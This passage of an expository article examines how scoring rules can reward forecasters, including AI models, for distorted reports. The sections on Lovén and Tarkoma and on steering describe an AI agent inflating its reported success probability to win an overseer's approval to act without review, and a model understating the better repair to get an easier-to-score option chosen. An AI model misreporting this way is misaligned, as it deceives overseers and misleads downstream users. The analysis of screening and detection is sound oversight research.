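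The side reward changes the inspection decision only if the model's belief is within 0.00002 of the threshold, where inspecting and skipping are almost equally good for the operator. A model with a belief of 0.25 could gain 0.0025 by reporting zero, but the operator would then skip a justified inspection, and the model's expected penalty would rise by 5. Its best report is 0.2, the lowest number that still leads to an inspection.

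The model therefore reports zero for every belief below the threshold and 0.2 for almost every belief above it, even when it believes the machine is 95% likely to fail. The operator asked for a probability and gets a yes/no answer written as a probability. The inspections are as good as before, so the change doesn't show up in the inspection score.

### When the report also wins permission to act

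The side reward in the machine example is tiny compared with the loss from a wrong decision. Lovén and Tarkoma study a case where it isn't tiny, and where the person who reads the report creates it. An AI agent needs an overseer's approval to carry out an action without human review. It has a private estimate of the chance that the action will succeed and reports a probability to the overseer. Its payoff depends on a strictly proper score for the report and on whether the overseer approves the action.

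The overseer gains from a success and loses from a failure, so approval is worthwhile only above a break-even probability of success. If the overseer gains 3 from a success, loses 2 from a failure and gets nothing from a refusal, that probability is 0.4. Lovén and Tarkoma's main example also has a break-even probability of 0.4. It uses the Brier score, and approval is worth 0.09 Brier points to the agent.

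An overseer who took reports at face value would approve every action reported at 0.4 or above. An agent that believes 0.15 could report 0.4, lose 0.25² = 0.0625, and gain 0.09. Any agent that believes at least 0.1 would get approval, including many whose actions will probably fail.

Lovén and Tarkoma's solution is to raise the bar until an agent exactly at break-even finds it just barely too expensive to pretend. That agent's cost of reporting r is (r − 0.4)², which equals 0.09 when r = 0.7. So the overseer approves reports of 0.7 or more:

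| Belief | Cost of reporting 0.7 | Best report | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.35 | No |
| 0.45 | 0.0625 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.8 | Yes |

Every agent above the break-even belief of 0.4 gets approval, and every agent below it is better off reporting honestly and being refused. An agent at exactly 0.4 is indifferent. The screening is therefore perfect whatever mix of beliefs the agents have. The overseer doesn't need a sharp cutoff and can make approval gradually more likely between 0.4 and 0.7, as long as the probability rises steeply enough near 0.7.

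However, the reports are badly distorted, because the agent reports every belief between 0.4 and 0.7 as exactly 0.7. This doesn't affect the overseer, whose approval decision is right either way, but it misleads anyone else who reads the number. An action that the agent thinks is 45% likely to succeed is reported as 70% likely. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a clinician who reads a triage score that another system has already used for its own approval decision. They add that averaging several such reports doesn't help if all of them are inflated, and that an insurer who sets a premium from the report would charge the wrong amount.

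The overseer can't get honest reports as well with these tools. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the only approval rules that keep every agent honest are those that ignore the report, and such rules don't screen anyone. A deduction for approval, like Boutilier's, does restore honesty, but it has to equal the full value of approval to the agent, and an overseer who inherits an already trained model may have no way to impose it. The deduction also wouldn't improve the approvals, which are already perfect, so an overseer who cares only about approvals has no reason to use it.

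The raised bar works because the Brier score puts weight on thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7, so the expected penalty grows with each further step of inflation. Lovén and Tarkoma note that scores optimized for a single decision tend to collapse this curvature, which would remove the bar their design depends on. Suppose all the weight, still 2 in total, is at 0.4. An agent that believes 0.37 then loses 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 in expected score by reporting anything above 0.4, whether 0.41 or 1. Approval is worth 0.09, so the agent inflates its report and is approved. Raising the bar has no effect, because the penalty is the same for every report above 0.4. All agents with beliefs above 0.355 get approval, and their reports can be any number from the bar to 1. A tailored score therefore protects its own decision only when the weight on the threshold is large compared with the side reward, as it is for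 the machine.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove these results for an agent that calculates its best report perfectly, and they acknowledge how this differs from deployed systems. The overseer has to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy, which for a trained model depends on its training. If the true value were 0.16 instead of 0.09, agents with beliefs as low as 0.3 would inflate their reports to reach the bar of 0.7. Their analysis also covers only one encounter, while a real overseer can keep records and withdraw permission from an agent whose reports turn out to be inflated.

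### How long a misreport takes to show

Keeping records is a slow way to detect a small misreport. Lovén and Tarkoma show that detecting an inflation of size D from outcomes takes on the order of 1/D² observations, and that no test can do fundamentally better. Each outcome is only a yes or a no, so over n forecasts, the observed frequency of an event with probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). It takes about 4p(1 − p)/D² forecasts for D to equal two standard errors, so halving D quadruples the number of forecasts needed.

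Under the Brier score, the machine model's report differs from the true risk of 0.15 by only 0.005. Detecting that difference would take about 20,400 nights, or 56 years. If the model reported 0.01 instead, 26 nights at the same true risk would be enough. A single failure would refute a report of zero, and at a risk of 0.15 the first failure comes after about a week on average.

The small misreport lasts much longer but does less damage each night. For the Brier score's imagined users, the nightly loss is D². Over all the nights the misreport lasts, this adds up to about 4p(1 − p), which is 0.51 here whether the misreport is 0.005 or 0.14. Monitoring therefore limits the harm to these users reasonably well at any size of misreport, provided someone does it and acts on the results.

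A frequency check also can't distinguish a misreport from an error, because an inflated 0.7 looks the same as a sincere 0.7 from an overconfident agent. The distribution of reports can help tell them apart. In the approval example, a large share of the reports would be exactly 0.7, and none would fall between 0.4 and 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest looking for such a pile-up when many agents report at once, because honest reports of smoothly varying beliefs would not produce one.

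### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

American television weather provides the best-known real case of forecasters apparently skewing their numbers for an audience. No decision-tailored score caused this, so the case can't test the whole mechanism, but it can show whether professional forecasts are distorted in one part of the scale while staying reliable in another. A side reward would produce that pattern wherever little opposes it.

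*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compares 169,163 of The Weather Channel's online rain forecasts with measurements from nearby weather stations. The forecasts covered 42 places in the United States between November 2004 and January 2006, and were made from zero to nine days ahead. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were reliable enough to use at face value. But when the same-day forecast was 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

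The company gave a same-day forecast of 0.2 on 4,930 occasions, more often than any other number and twice as often as 0.1. A user with a threshold of 0.1, the ratio that Stephenson takes as typical for weather warnings, would have paid for protection on all of those days, though doing nothing would have been cheaper. Yet relabelling every 0.2 as 0.055 would have improved the Brier score of the same-day forecasts by only about 0.006, from 0.095.

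The popular explanation is that The Weather Channel was pleasing its audience. The statistician Nate Silver gave this account in a 2012 book, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Econlib (2014). People who get wet after a dry forecast blame the forecaster, while people who get an unexpected sunny day are simply pleased. Silver reported that the bias was deliberate and that the company was willing to admit it. Bruce Rose, a meteorologist there, told him that if the forecast "has zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble". ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) also describes the "wet bias" as a deliberate exaggeration, which Eric Floehr found in the forecasts of both The Weather Channel and its competitor AccuWeather.

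Bickel and Kim, who also worked closely with Rose, suggest a more mundane cause. The company's forecasters set the probabilities indirectly. They changed a verbal forecast, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. Any chance of rain up to 29% counted as dry. If the computer guidance gave 40% and a forecaster overruled it with a dry forecast, the software would presumably lower the number to just under the cutoff, even if the forecaster thought rain very unlikely. Bickel and Kim offer this only as a possibility, but it would explain both the excess of 0.2 forecasts and the shortage of 0.1s. The numbers below the cutoff are also a kind of free region, since they all went with the same words and the software did not adjust them any further toward the forecaster's actual estimate.

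Both explanations could be true, since the software could have produced the bias and the company could have left it alone because viewers didn't object. But if viewers' dislike of surprise rain caused the bias, forecasts should be too high wherever the public sees them, while a software quirk should affect only the forecasts that people edit. Forecasters rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead, and the evidence there is mixed. The average forecast was slightly too low at seven days but too high at eight and nine.

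A much larger follow-up makes the audience explanation look weaker as a general account. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, analysed almost 13 million forecasts for 734 stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The study left out same-day forecasts, where the original bias was most striking, but it did include forecasts for the next day:

| The Weather Channel, next-day forecasts | Average forecast minus frequency of rain, October–March | Same, April–September |
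|---|---|---|
| 2004–06 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| 2008–10 | 0.032 | 0.006 |

In the first study, the bias occurred mostly in summer, which would fit the explanation that viewers resent unexpected rain because it spoils outdoor plans. In the second, it had almost disappeared in summer and more than doubled in winter. Viewers' tastes are unlikely to have reversed in four years, so changes in the company's models or procedures seem a better explanation. The Weather Channel's forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too dry on average in both seasons. Forecasts from CustomWeather, another commercial provider, were also too dry on average at every range the study covered, so not all commercial forecasters have a wet bias.

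The audience explanation still has some support, because The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were wetter in both seasons than those of the government's National Weather Service, which has less reason to worry about ratings. We would expect that difference if The Weather Channel were raising its numbers to avoid complaints. In the same comparison, the National Weather Service's forecasts were too dry on average, by 0.017 in winter and 0.030 in summer.

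There is better evidence of deliberate shading in the middle of the scale. Both studies found that The Weather Channel avoided forecasts of 0.5. In the first, its eight-day forecasts included 4,082 of 0.6 and only 95 of 0.5. Bickel and colleagues report that the company did this on purpose, because it believed users would take 0.5 as an admission of ignorance. But it rained on only about 22% of days, so a forecast of 0.5 would have meant that rain was much more likely than usual. Moving an honest 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier penalty, and the company evidently cared more about looking decisive.

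## Forecasts about options that are not chosen

Rain doesn't depend on the forecast, so Bickel and colleagues could check every rain forecast they collected. Forecasts about the results of an action are harder to check. Suppose an operator must choose between two repairs, and a model forecasts how likely each is to work. The operator tries only one, so nobody can check the forecast for the other.

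Even a strictly proper score can't penalize a misreport about a rejected option, because the outcome that would test it never happens. This freedom to misreport differs from a free region, which comes from the shape of the score.

### Steering the choice

Suppose the machine has broken down and the operator has time for one repair. Replacing the faulty part has a 50% chance of working, and patching it has a 25% chance. The model has estimated both chances correctly. It reports a probability for each repair, the operator carries out the repair with the higher reported probability, and only the forecast for that repair receives a Brier penalty. The probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm, which Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) adapt to the Brier score in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

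| Report for replacing | Report for patching | Operator's choice | True chance of success | Model's expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | Replace | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | Patch | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The model scores better by understating the better repair, but this halves the chance of a working machine. The operator can check only the forecast for the patch, which is honest.

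Strict properness doesn't prevent this because it only compares different reports about the same event. The p(1 − p) part of the Brier penalty, which is highest at one half, is normally outside the forecaster's control. Here the model's report determines which event the operator observes, so the model has an incentive to steer the operator towards the event that is easier to predict. The log score has the same problem, with expected penalties of 0.69 for the honest report and 0.56 for the misreport. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) gives an extreme case in which an adviser scored with the Brier score prefers an action that is certain to end badly over the best action, if the best action's outcome is uncertain.

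Independent checking of the outcome doesn't help either. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) designs payment systems that stop advisers from influencing the evidence used to score them, but lists the link between advice and decisions as one of the problems these systems don't solve.

A model trained only on past records gets no reward for steering decisions, since its forecasts can't change what people already did. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes several ways steering could still arise. A model might search for the report with the best expected score, developers might select among models by their scores in use, or what a model learned from historical data might generalize badly once its forecasts influence decisions.

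### Always taking the best-looking option

Othman and Sandholm introduced this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), using a decision maker who always takes the option with the highest reported chance of success. Chen and Kash summarize and extend their results in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011). If the decision maker chooses without randomizing, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option strictly best. But a scoring rule can make honesty about the chosen option strictly best and full honesty optimal, though other reports may tie with full honesty.

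Othman and Sandholm's score for this purpose amounts to the Brier penalty with a refund of 1 whenever the chosen option succeeds. An honest forecaster then expects

p(1 − p) − p = −p²,

which falls as the chance of success rises. For the machine, the honest report has an expected penalty of −0.25 and the misreport −0.0625, so the model now wants the operator to replace the part.

The refund requires the decision maker to say in advance which outcomes are good. Hudson calls a score symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, as the Brier score does, and notes that no symmetric score for a single forecaster can achieve what the refund does.

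The model can also still give the patch any probability below 0.5 without changing its penalty, whatever happens to the machine. If the replacement part turns out to be out of stock, the operator has to decide whether the patch is worth trying, and the reported probability could be 0.01 or 0.49. Boeken and colleagues show that when the decision maker simply picks the option that looks best, reports about rejected options can affect any proper score only by changing the choice.

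The problem is worse with several forecasters. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which run a separate prediction market for each option. The decision maker uses the final forecasts to choose an option, and bets on the other options are void. In one common design, each trader changes the current forecast and is paid by how much the change improves the forecast's score.

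*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how this fails. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market's forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is 1/3. An honest correction earns nothing, because the company then invests in wind and the bets on solar are void. If the trader also reports that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the trader expects to earn (2/3 − 1/3)², or about 0.11 Brier points. A refund for success wouldn't help, because traders earn the difference between two scores and the refund cancels out. Othman and Sandholm showed that every scoring rule allows some manipulation of this kind when the decision maker always takes the option that looks best.

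### Giving every option a chance

Chen and Kash found a way to make honest forecasts strictly best for every option, as long as the decision maker chooses each option with positive probability. This condition is called full support.

Chen and colleagues proved that the decision maker in a decision market must randomize among all the options if honesty is to be each forecaster's only best report. Suppose the operator will certainly not patch the machine, and two forecasters agree about replacing the part but disagree about patching. Any given report has the same expected score for both, so the same reports are best for both. Their honest reports differ, so honesty can't be the only best report for each. With a single forecaster there are exceptions, but the decision maker still has to randomize after almost every report.

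Randomizing is not enough on its own. The score must also divide each penalty by the probability of the option that the decision maker took. Suppose the operator carries out the higher-rated repair 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. If the operator replaces the part, the model pays its Brier penalty divided by 0.95. If the operator patches it, the model pays 20 times the usual penalty. When the model works out its expected penalty, the probabilities cancel:

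0.95 × (replacement penalty / 0.95) + 0.05 × (patch penalty / 0.05) = replacement penalty + patch penalty.

The model's expected penalty therefore includes both forecasts, as if the operator had tried both repairs. With honest reports, it is 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Reporting 0.2 for the replacement adds 0.09, and steering the operator toward the patch does not reduce the penalty. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly only if every question might be marked and the rarely marked ones count for more.

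Other ways of combining randomness with a score can fail in a market. Chen and Kash describe a randomized decision rule and a score that keep a single forecaster honest. But if a market using them has already reached the correct probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, a trader can profit by changing both to 0.75, and this hides which option is better. Dividing the score by the probability of choosing the option avoids this problem. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) examines how to run decision markets with tradable securities instead of scores.

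Randomizing means the decision maker sometimes takes an option that looks worse. In the repair example, doing so 5% of the time lowers the overall chance of success from 50% to 48.75%, which an operator might accept. But full support requires giving every option some chance, including repairs that could injure someone. Hudson doubts that people can commit to a terrible action because a random number generator selected it, and a forecaster who doesn't believe the commitment has no reason to be honest about that action. Making the probability tiny doesn't solve this. At one in 10,000, the penalty is 10,000 times its usual size but rarely applies, so a model in training would need an enormous number of examples to learn from it.

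Randomizing also can't cancel a side reward that comes from the decision itself. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that the method relies on the decision maker controlling the forecaster's payoff. If an AI agent values permission to act for its own sake, the overseer can't rescale that payoff.

### The recommendation and its expected value

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an adviser who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and a decision maker who won't randomize and always follows the recommendation. They prove that a proper score can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and about that action's expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes to the decision maker.

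Suppose a repair can leave a machine broken (worth 0), running at half speed (worth 50) or running at full speed (worth 100). A cautious repair is certain to give half speed. A risky repair is equally likely to leave the machine broken or running at full speed. Both are worth 50 on average, but the Brier score has a lower expected penalty for the cautious repair because its outcome is certain. An adviser would therefore still recommend the cautious repair if the risky one were worth slightly more on average, say 51. To prevent this, a score must give an honest adviser the same expected penalty for any two actions with the same average value.

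That requirement is what creates the freedom. Fix one report, and imagine the adviser's belief moving along a straight line through it, with the average value staying the same. The report's expected penalty also changes in a straight line, since it is an average weighted by the believed probabilities. It can never fall below the honest penalty, which is constant along this line, and the two are equal where the belief matches the report. A straight line that touches a level floor and continues on both sides must lie flat along the floor. The report therefore has the same expected penalty as honesty for every belief on the line. (For the line to continue past the report, the report must give some probability to every outcome that the adviser considers possible.)

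Suppose the adviser recommends a repair that it believes has a 40% chance of leaving the machine broken, a 20% chance of half speed and a 40% chance of full speed. It can report 1%, 98% and 1% without raising its expected penalty, because both forecasts give an average output of half speed. An operator who cares only about average output still gets the right figure, but a safety manager who needs to know the chance that the machine stays broken would read 1% instead of 40%. This can't happen with only two outcomes, because the average value then determines the probability.

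Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that every proper score of this kind works like giving or selling the adviser shares in the decision maker's project. Owning shares makes the adviser want the project to succeed. If each further share costs more than the last, the adviser buys until the price reaches a share's expected value, so the number bought reveals that value. In the Brier penalty with a refund, for example, if each share pays 1 for a success, reporting q is equivalent to buying 2q shares for a total price of q². With several advisers, the rules must also forbid short-selling, because an adviser with a short position profits when the project fails.

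### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's proposal extracts a full and honest forecast for the chosen action without randomizing or placing a value on outcomes. It uses two predictors, and each one's penalty is its own proper score minus the other's, so the two penalties always sum to zero. If the predictors disagree about an option, the decision maker believes the more optimistic forecast.

Suppose both predictors know the true probabilities for the two repairs. If both report honestly, their penalties cancel and each expects a score of zero. If both report 0.2 for the replacement, the operator patches the machine and each still expects zero, since the easier forecast helps them equally. But either predictor could then switch to 0.5. The operator would believe the higher number and replace the part, and the predictor that switched would beat the other by 0.09, so joint understatement is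 unstable. Jointly overstating the patch's probability is similarly unstable, because one predictor can report the honest number and win while the other's exaggeration still determines the choice.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best option and both predictors report its outcome probabilities honestly. An equilibrium is a set of reports where neither predictor can do better by changing only its own report. Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores can achieve this.

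Competition also limits misreports about rejected options, but only when the options are close. To exploit a false report about the patch, the other predictor would have to get the operator to choose it, by reporting slightly more than 0.5. If the true probability is 0.25, that exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0625. It gains an advantage only if the first predictor's report is wrong by more than 0.25, so the first predictor can safely report anything from 0 to 0.5. If the true probability were 0.45, only reports between 0.40 and 0.50 would be safe. A decision maker can get strict honesty about more options by randomizing among those it is willing to take, while giving dangerous ones zero probability.

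The proofs assume that both predictors know the same true probabilities. A predictor with better information about one option would gain by steering the decision toward that option, where it would outscore its rival. Hudson leaves relaxing this assumption to future work.

A simpler method also uses two predictors. One recommends an action and earns a share of the resulting value. The other forecasts the result of that action under an ordinary proper score and has no influence over the choice. The decision maker again gets the best action and an honest forecast of its outcome, even if the predictors have different beliefs. However, someone has to put a value on the actual result. Hudson's method avoids that step, which matters if values are hard to specify or if the action could affect how people judge its result. But it requires the decision maker to compare whole predicted distributions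 instead of judging one result, which could be harder to do and easier for a predictor to exploit. The case for Hudson's method is clearer for people whose preferences don't reduce to maximizing an average value, since paying a predictor a share of the value wouldn't fit those preferences.

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded steering by letting the model learn from how its forecasts affected the decision. Under the ordinary log score, the model became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already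 learned it. A version using two slightly different forecasts from the same model did this faster than removing the reward for steering. The main simulation gave every action some chance of being chosen, so it didn't test the proof's case of a decision without randomness, but excluding the worse half of the actions gave similar results.

### Known gaps and repeated outcomes

Boeken and colleagues study forecasts that change what they predict. If a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads officials to impose social distancing, those cases may not occur. In such situations, any number the forecaster gives may turn out to be wrong. Making a separate forecast for each possible response makes a correct forecast possible again, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. But the forecaster can still gain by influencing which response is chosen, so they propose two changes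 to the scoring.

One approach requires the decision maker to know that the options differ in value by more than some minimum gap. Suppose the operator knows that the two repairs' chances of success differ by more than 0.2. The model's total penalty is 0.2 times its Brier penalty, plus 1 if the chosen repair fails. Honesty then has an expected penalty of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, against 0.7875 for steering the operator toward the patch. The penalty for failure gives the model an incentive to get the best repair chosen, and the Brier penalty makes honesty about that repair strictly best. This approach goes beyond Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit because it can elicit the whole outcome distribution for the chosen action. However, it rules out options of nearly equal value, which their result allows.

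If the gap in average value between the options is smaller than expected, steering can again lower the model's expected penalty. Suppose a cautious repair is certain to give half speed, while a risky one has a 54% chance of giving full speed and otherwise has no effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average values are 0.50 and 0.54. If the penalty is lost value plus 0.2 times a Brier penalty for the full forecast, the expected penalty is 0.50 for the cautious repair and about 0.51 for the risky one, so the model is penalized less when the operator chooses the worse repair. The operator could guard against this by giving the forecast less weight, but then a smaller side reward would be enough to distort the forecast.

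The other proposal removes the advantage of easy predictions. Boeken and colleagues subtract an estimate of the penalty that even an honest forecaster would expect. For the Brier score, this leaves only (p − q)², the part due to the misreport. The estimate requires at least two outcomes for each action scored, so the method is better suited to a decision shared by many similar machines than to a single repair. The adjusted score also gives the model no incentive to favor one repair over the other. A model that reports 0.2 for the replacement and 0.25 for the patch still has an expected penalty of zero, because the operator patches the machines and the forecast for patching is correct.

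## What a misreport costs when the forecast is used for a new decision

People often reuse forecasts. An estimate of tonight's risk of failure may later guide decisions about spare parts, insurance or staffing. Each of those decisions has its own threshold, so a misreport that didn't harm the first user can seriously harm the next.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.15 to failure but reports 0.01, and the operator rightly skips the inspection. The manufacturer then offers a remote check that costs 5 and prevents the failure just as well, so the threshold for this new decision is 0.05. An operator who relies on the report skips the check too, and is 10 worse off in expectation than if they had bought it.

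As with the imagined users behind a proper score, a misreport affects a new user only if the user's threshold, s, lies between the model's belief, p, and the report. If the user stands to lose L, the regret is then

L|p − s|,

and otherwise it is zero. When the score has no weight between the belief and the report, the user loses the money and the model pays no penalty.

The report determines which users lose, but it doesn't appear in the formula for how much they lose. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.04 therefore wouldn't help the user with a threshold of 0.05. Users with thresholds just above 0.01 lose the most, almost 14 for every 100 at stake. Losses can be much larger when the model's true estimate is above the inspection threshold. A model that estimates a 95% chance of failure can report 0.2 without penalty, and a user with a threshold of 0.25 who relies on that report will do nothing, for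 an expected loss of 70.

All of this assumes the model's belief is correct. If the true risk were 0.03, skipping the remote check would have been the right decision, and the misreport would, by luck, have cancelled the model's error and saved the operator 2 on average.

### The loss over many forecasts

Suppose a model's beliefs are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Roulston and Smith make the same assumption in *The boy who cried wolf* to simplify their analysis of weather warnings. Suppose it also reports 0 when its belief is below 0.2 and 1 otherwise. The inspection decisions are then exactly as good as they would be with honest reports.

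A new user also stands to lose 100, but protection costs this user 60, so the threshold is 0.6. With honest reports, the user protects on 40% of occasions, which costs an average of 24 over all occasions. The other 60% have an average risk of 0.3, so losses add 18, for a total of 42. With reports of 0 and 1, the user protects on 80% of occasions, which costs an average of 48 over all occasions. The other 20% have an average risk of 0.1, so losses add 2, for a total of 50.

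A user with no forecast would also pay 50. The event happens half the time, so never protecting costs 50 and always protecting costs 60. For this user, the misreports remove the whole benefit of an accurate model.

The missing 8 comes from the 40% of occasions when the belief is between 0.2 and 0.6 and the user protects needlessly, with an average regret of 20. Reporting 0.2 instead of 1 wouldn't help, because the user would then never protect and would again pay 50.

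### Relative economic value

Meteorologists measure this kind of benefit with relative economic value, which Richardson defines as the saving from a forecast divided by the saving from a perfect one:

V = (cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast).

A user without a forecast is assumed to know how often the event happens and to choose the cheaper of always protecting and never protecting. A value of 1 means the forecast saves as much as a perfect one would, 0 means it saves nothing, and a negative value means the user would be better off ignoring it. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give an example of converting this value into money. If perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, forecasts with an overall value of 0.2 would save it €20 billion.

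With a perfect forecast, the user with a threshold of 0.6 would protect only when the event was coming, which is half the time, so the average cost would be 30. Honest reports therefore have a value of (50 − 42)/(50 − 30) = 0.4, and the misreports have a value of zero. Repeating the calculation for every cost-loss ratio gives a value curve. The table shows some points on the curves for honest reports and for reports of 0 and 1, with a loss of 100 throughout.

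| New threshold | Cost, no forecast | Cost, honest reports | Cost, reports of 0 or 1 | Value, honest | Value, 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 4.9 | 6 | 0.05 | −0.40 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 32 | 34 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 42 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 42 | 50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 48 | 66 | 0.20 | −1.60 |

The two curves touch only at 0.2, the threshold the model was scored on. The misreports still have some value at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6, but they do harm outside that range. At 0.8, a user who trusts the model has a loss of 66, compared with 50 for a user who ignores it.

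Richardson also connects value to the Brier score. Take users spread evenly over all thresholds, add up what the forecast saves them, and divide by what perfect forecasts would save them. The result is the Brier skill score, which is the percentage improvement in Brier score over always forecasting the event's average frequency. It is 0.33 for the honest reports here and −0.36 for the reports of 0 and 1. (Palmer and Richardson loosely describe it as the average height of the value curve. The honest curve has an average height of only 0.25, because a plain average ignores the larger sums at stake for users near the middle.)

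### Equal accuracy, unequal value

A new user who can't see the value curve might look at the model's overall accuracy instead. According to Doswell and Brooks's summary in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* (1998), Murphy and Ehrendorfer (1987) found that a single accuracy score typically determines a forecast's value only under strong simplifying assumptions, and that value can even fall as accuracy rises.

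Suppose two honest, well-calibrated models forecast failures that happen on 10% of nights. The first gives a failure probability of 0.04 on half the nights and 0.16 on the other half. The second gives 0.08 on 90% of nights and 0.28 on the rest. Both have an average Brier score of 0.0864.

| | First model (0.04 or 0.16) | Second model (0.08 or 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.0864 | 0.0864 |
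| Value at a threshold of 0.05 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Value at a threshold of 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |

The first model's forecasts never reach 0.2, so they can't help the inspection operator, but they let the user whose threshold is 0.05 skip unnecessary protection. The second model helps the operator but not that user. If developers improved the first model so that it reported 0.03 and 0.17, its Brier score would be better than the second model's, but an operator who switched to it would still lose all the value the second model provided.

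Real forecasts can show a similar mismatch. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which occurred about 2% of the time. The Brier skill score was 0.06, which looks close to useless, but some users with very low cost-loss ratios could get about 60% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. The Brier score weights users at all cost-loss ratios equally, and hardly any users with higher ratios could benefit from forecasts of such a rare event.

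### Thunderstorm forecasts in Australia

For each threshold from 0 to 1, a Murphy diagram plots the average avoidable loss to a user who takes the forecasts at face value. The area under the curve is the Brier score. If one system's curve is lower than another's everywhere, that system scores better under every proper score. If the curves cross, which system ranks first depends on the proper score.

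*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) presents Murphy diagrams for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's thunderstorm forecasts in the summer of 2022–23. Each forecast gave the chance of lightning within 10 km of a point during one day. An automated system, AutoFcst, produced the first version, which meteorologists edited to make the official forecast. The analysis focused on the tropical waters north of Australia.

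The meteorologists made two main edits to the next day's forecasts. First, they changed the numbers just enough to match an outlook that a specialist team issued each morning. The outlook classed areas as having no thunderstorms (a chance below 9.5%), thunderstorms possible (up to 29.5%) or thunderstorms likely. Then, over most of the tropics, they raised the chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30% wherever the chance of rain was above 34%, so that the public forecast would show a storm icon. Finally, they smoothed any sharp edges that these edits left on the map.

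Where the outlook said only "possible", the raised number no longer matched the specialists' judgment, so it was a misreport, though an openly documented one. The number was raised for the sake of the icon, but anyone using the probabilities also got the raised number.

The official forecasts did worse than AutoFcst for users with thresholds from 22% to 29%, and did as well or better for everyone else. The gap was widest near 28%. Loveday and colleagues attribute this to the first edit, because meteorologists often capped forecasts just below 30% to fit the "possible" category. But a cap can't directly have this effect. Lowering a forecast from 45% to 29% makes no difference to a user with a threshold of 25%, who acts either way, whereas raising a forecast from 15% to 30% makes that user act.

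Another of their results points to the icon. They scored the specialists' outlook and the official forecasts at the outlook's two thresholds, 9.5% and 29.5%, and the outlook did better by 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.075). After the first edit, the official numbers agreed with the outlook, so the two should have scored about the same. The drop must therefore have come mostly from the icon edit and the smoothing. It left the official forecasts slightly behind AutoFcst on this score, though they were still ahead under the Brier score.

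The icon edit could also explain why the harm starts at a threshold of 22%. Raising a forecast past a user's threshold helps that user if the true chance is above the threshold and hurts them if it is below. The harm would therefore start near 22% if thunderstorms occurred about 22% of the time when meteorologists raised the number. This is an inference, because the study doesn't test the icon edit separately from the smoothing.

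### When a biased forecast is worth more

A distorted forecast sometimes suits a particular user better than an undistorted one. Thornes and Stephenson (2001), in *How to judge the quality and value of weather forecast products*, compared two companies' snow forecasts for a stretch of the M62 motorway in northern England on the 77 nights in the winter of 1995–96 when the road surface was at 5 °C or below. Thornes (2002) presents the same case in *The Quality and Value of Road Weather Forecasts*. Treating the road cost about £20,000 a night, and leaving it untreated on a bad night cost about £160,000, so treatment was worthwhile when the probability of a bad night was above 0.125.

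| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Snow forecast, snow fell | 9 | 15 |
| Snow forecast, no snow | 7 | 15 |
| Snow not forecast, snow fell | 7 | 1 |
| Snow not forecast, no snow | 54 | 46 |
| Nights forecast correctly | 63 | 61 |
| Total cost to the road authority | £1.44 million | £0.76 million |
| Relative economic value | 0.08 | 0.64 |

Provider A forecast snow on exactly as many nights as it fell and was right slightly more often than Provider B. But Provider B, which forecast snow almost twice as often as it fell, would have saved the authority £680,000 more. Thornes notes that British road authorities judged their frost forecasts by the percentage that were correct, with a target of 86%, and Provider A's snow forecasts would have scored higher on that measure.

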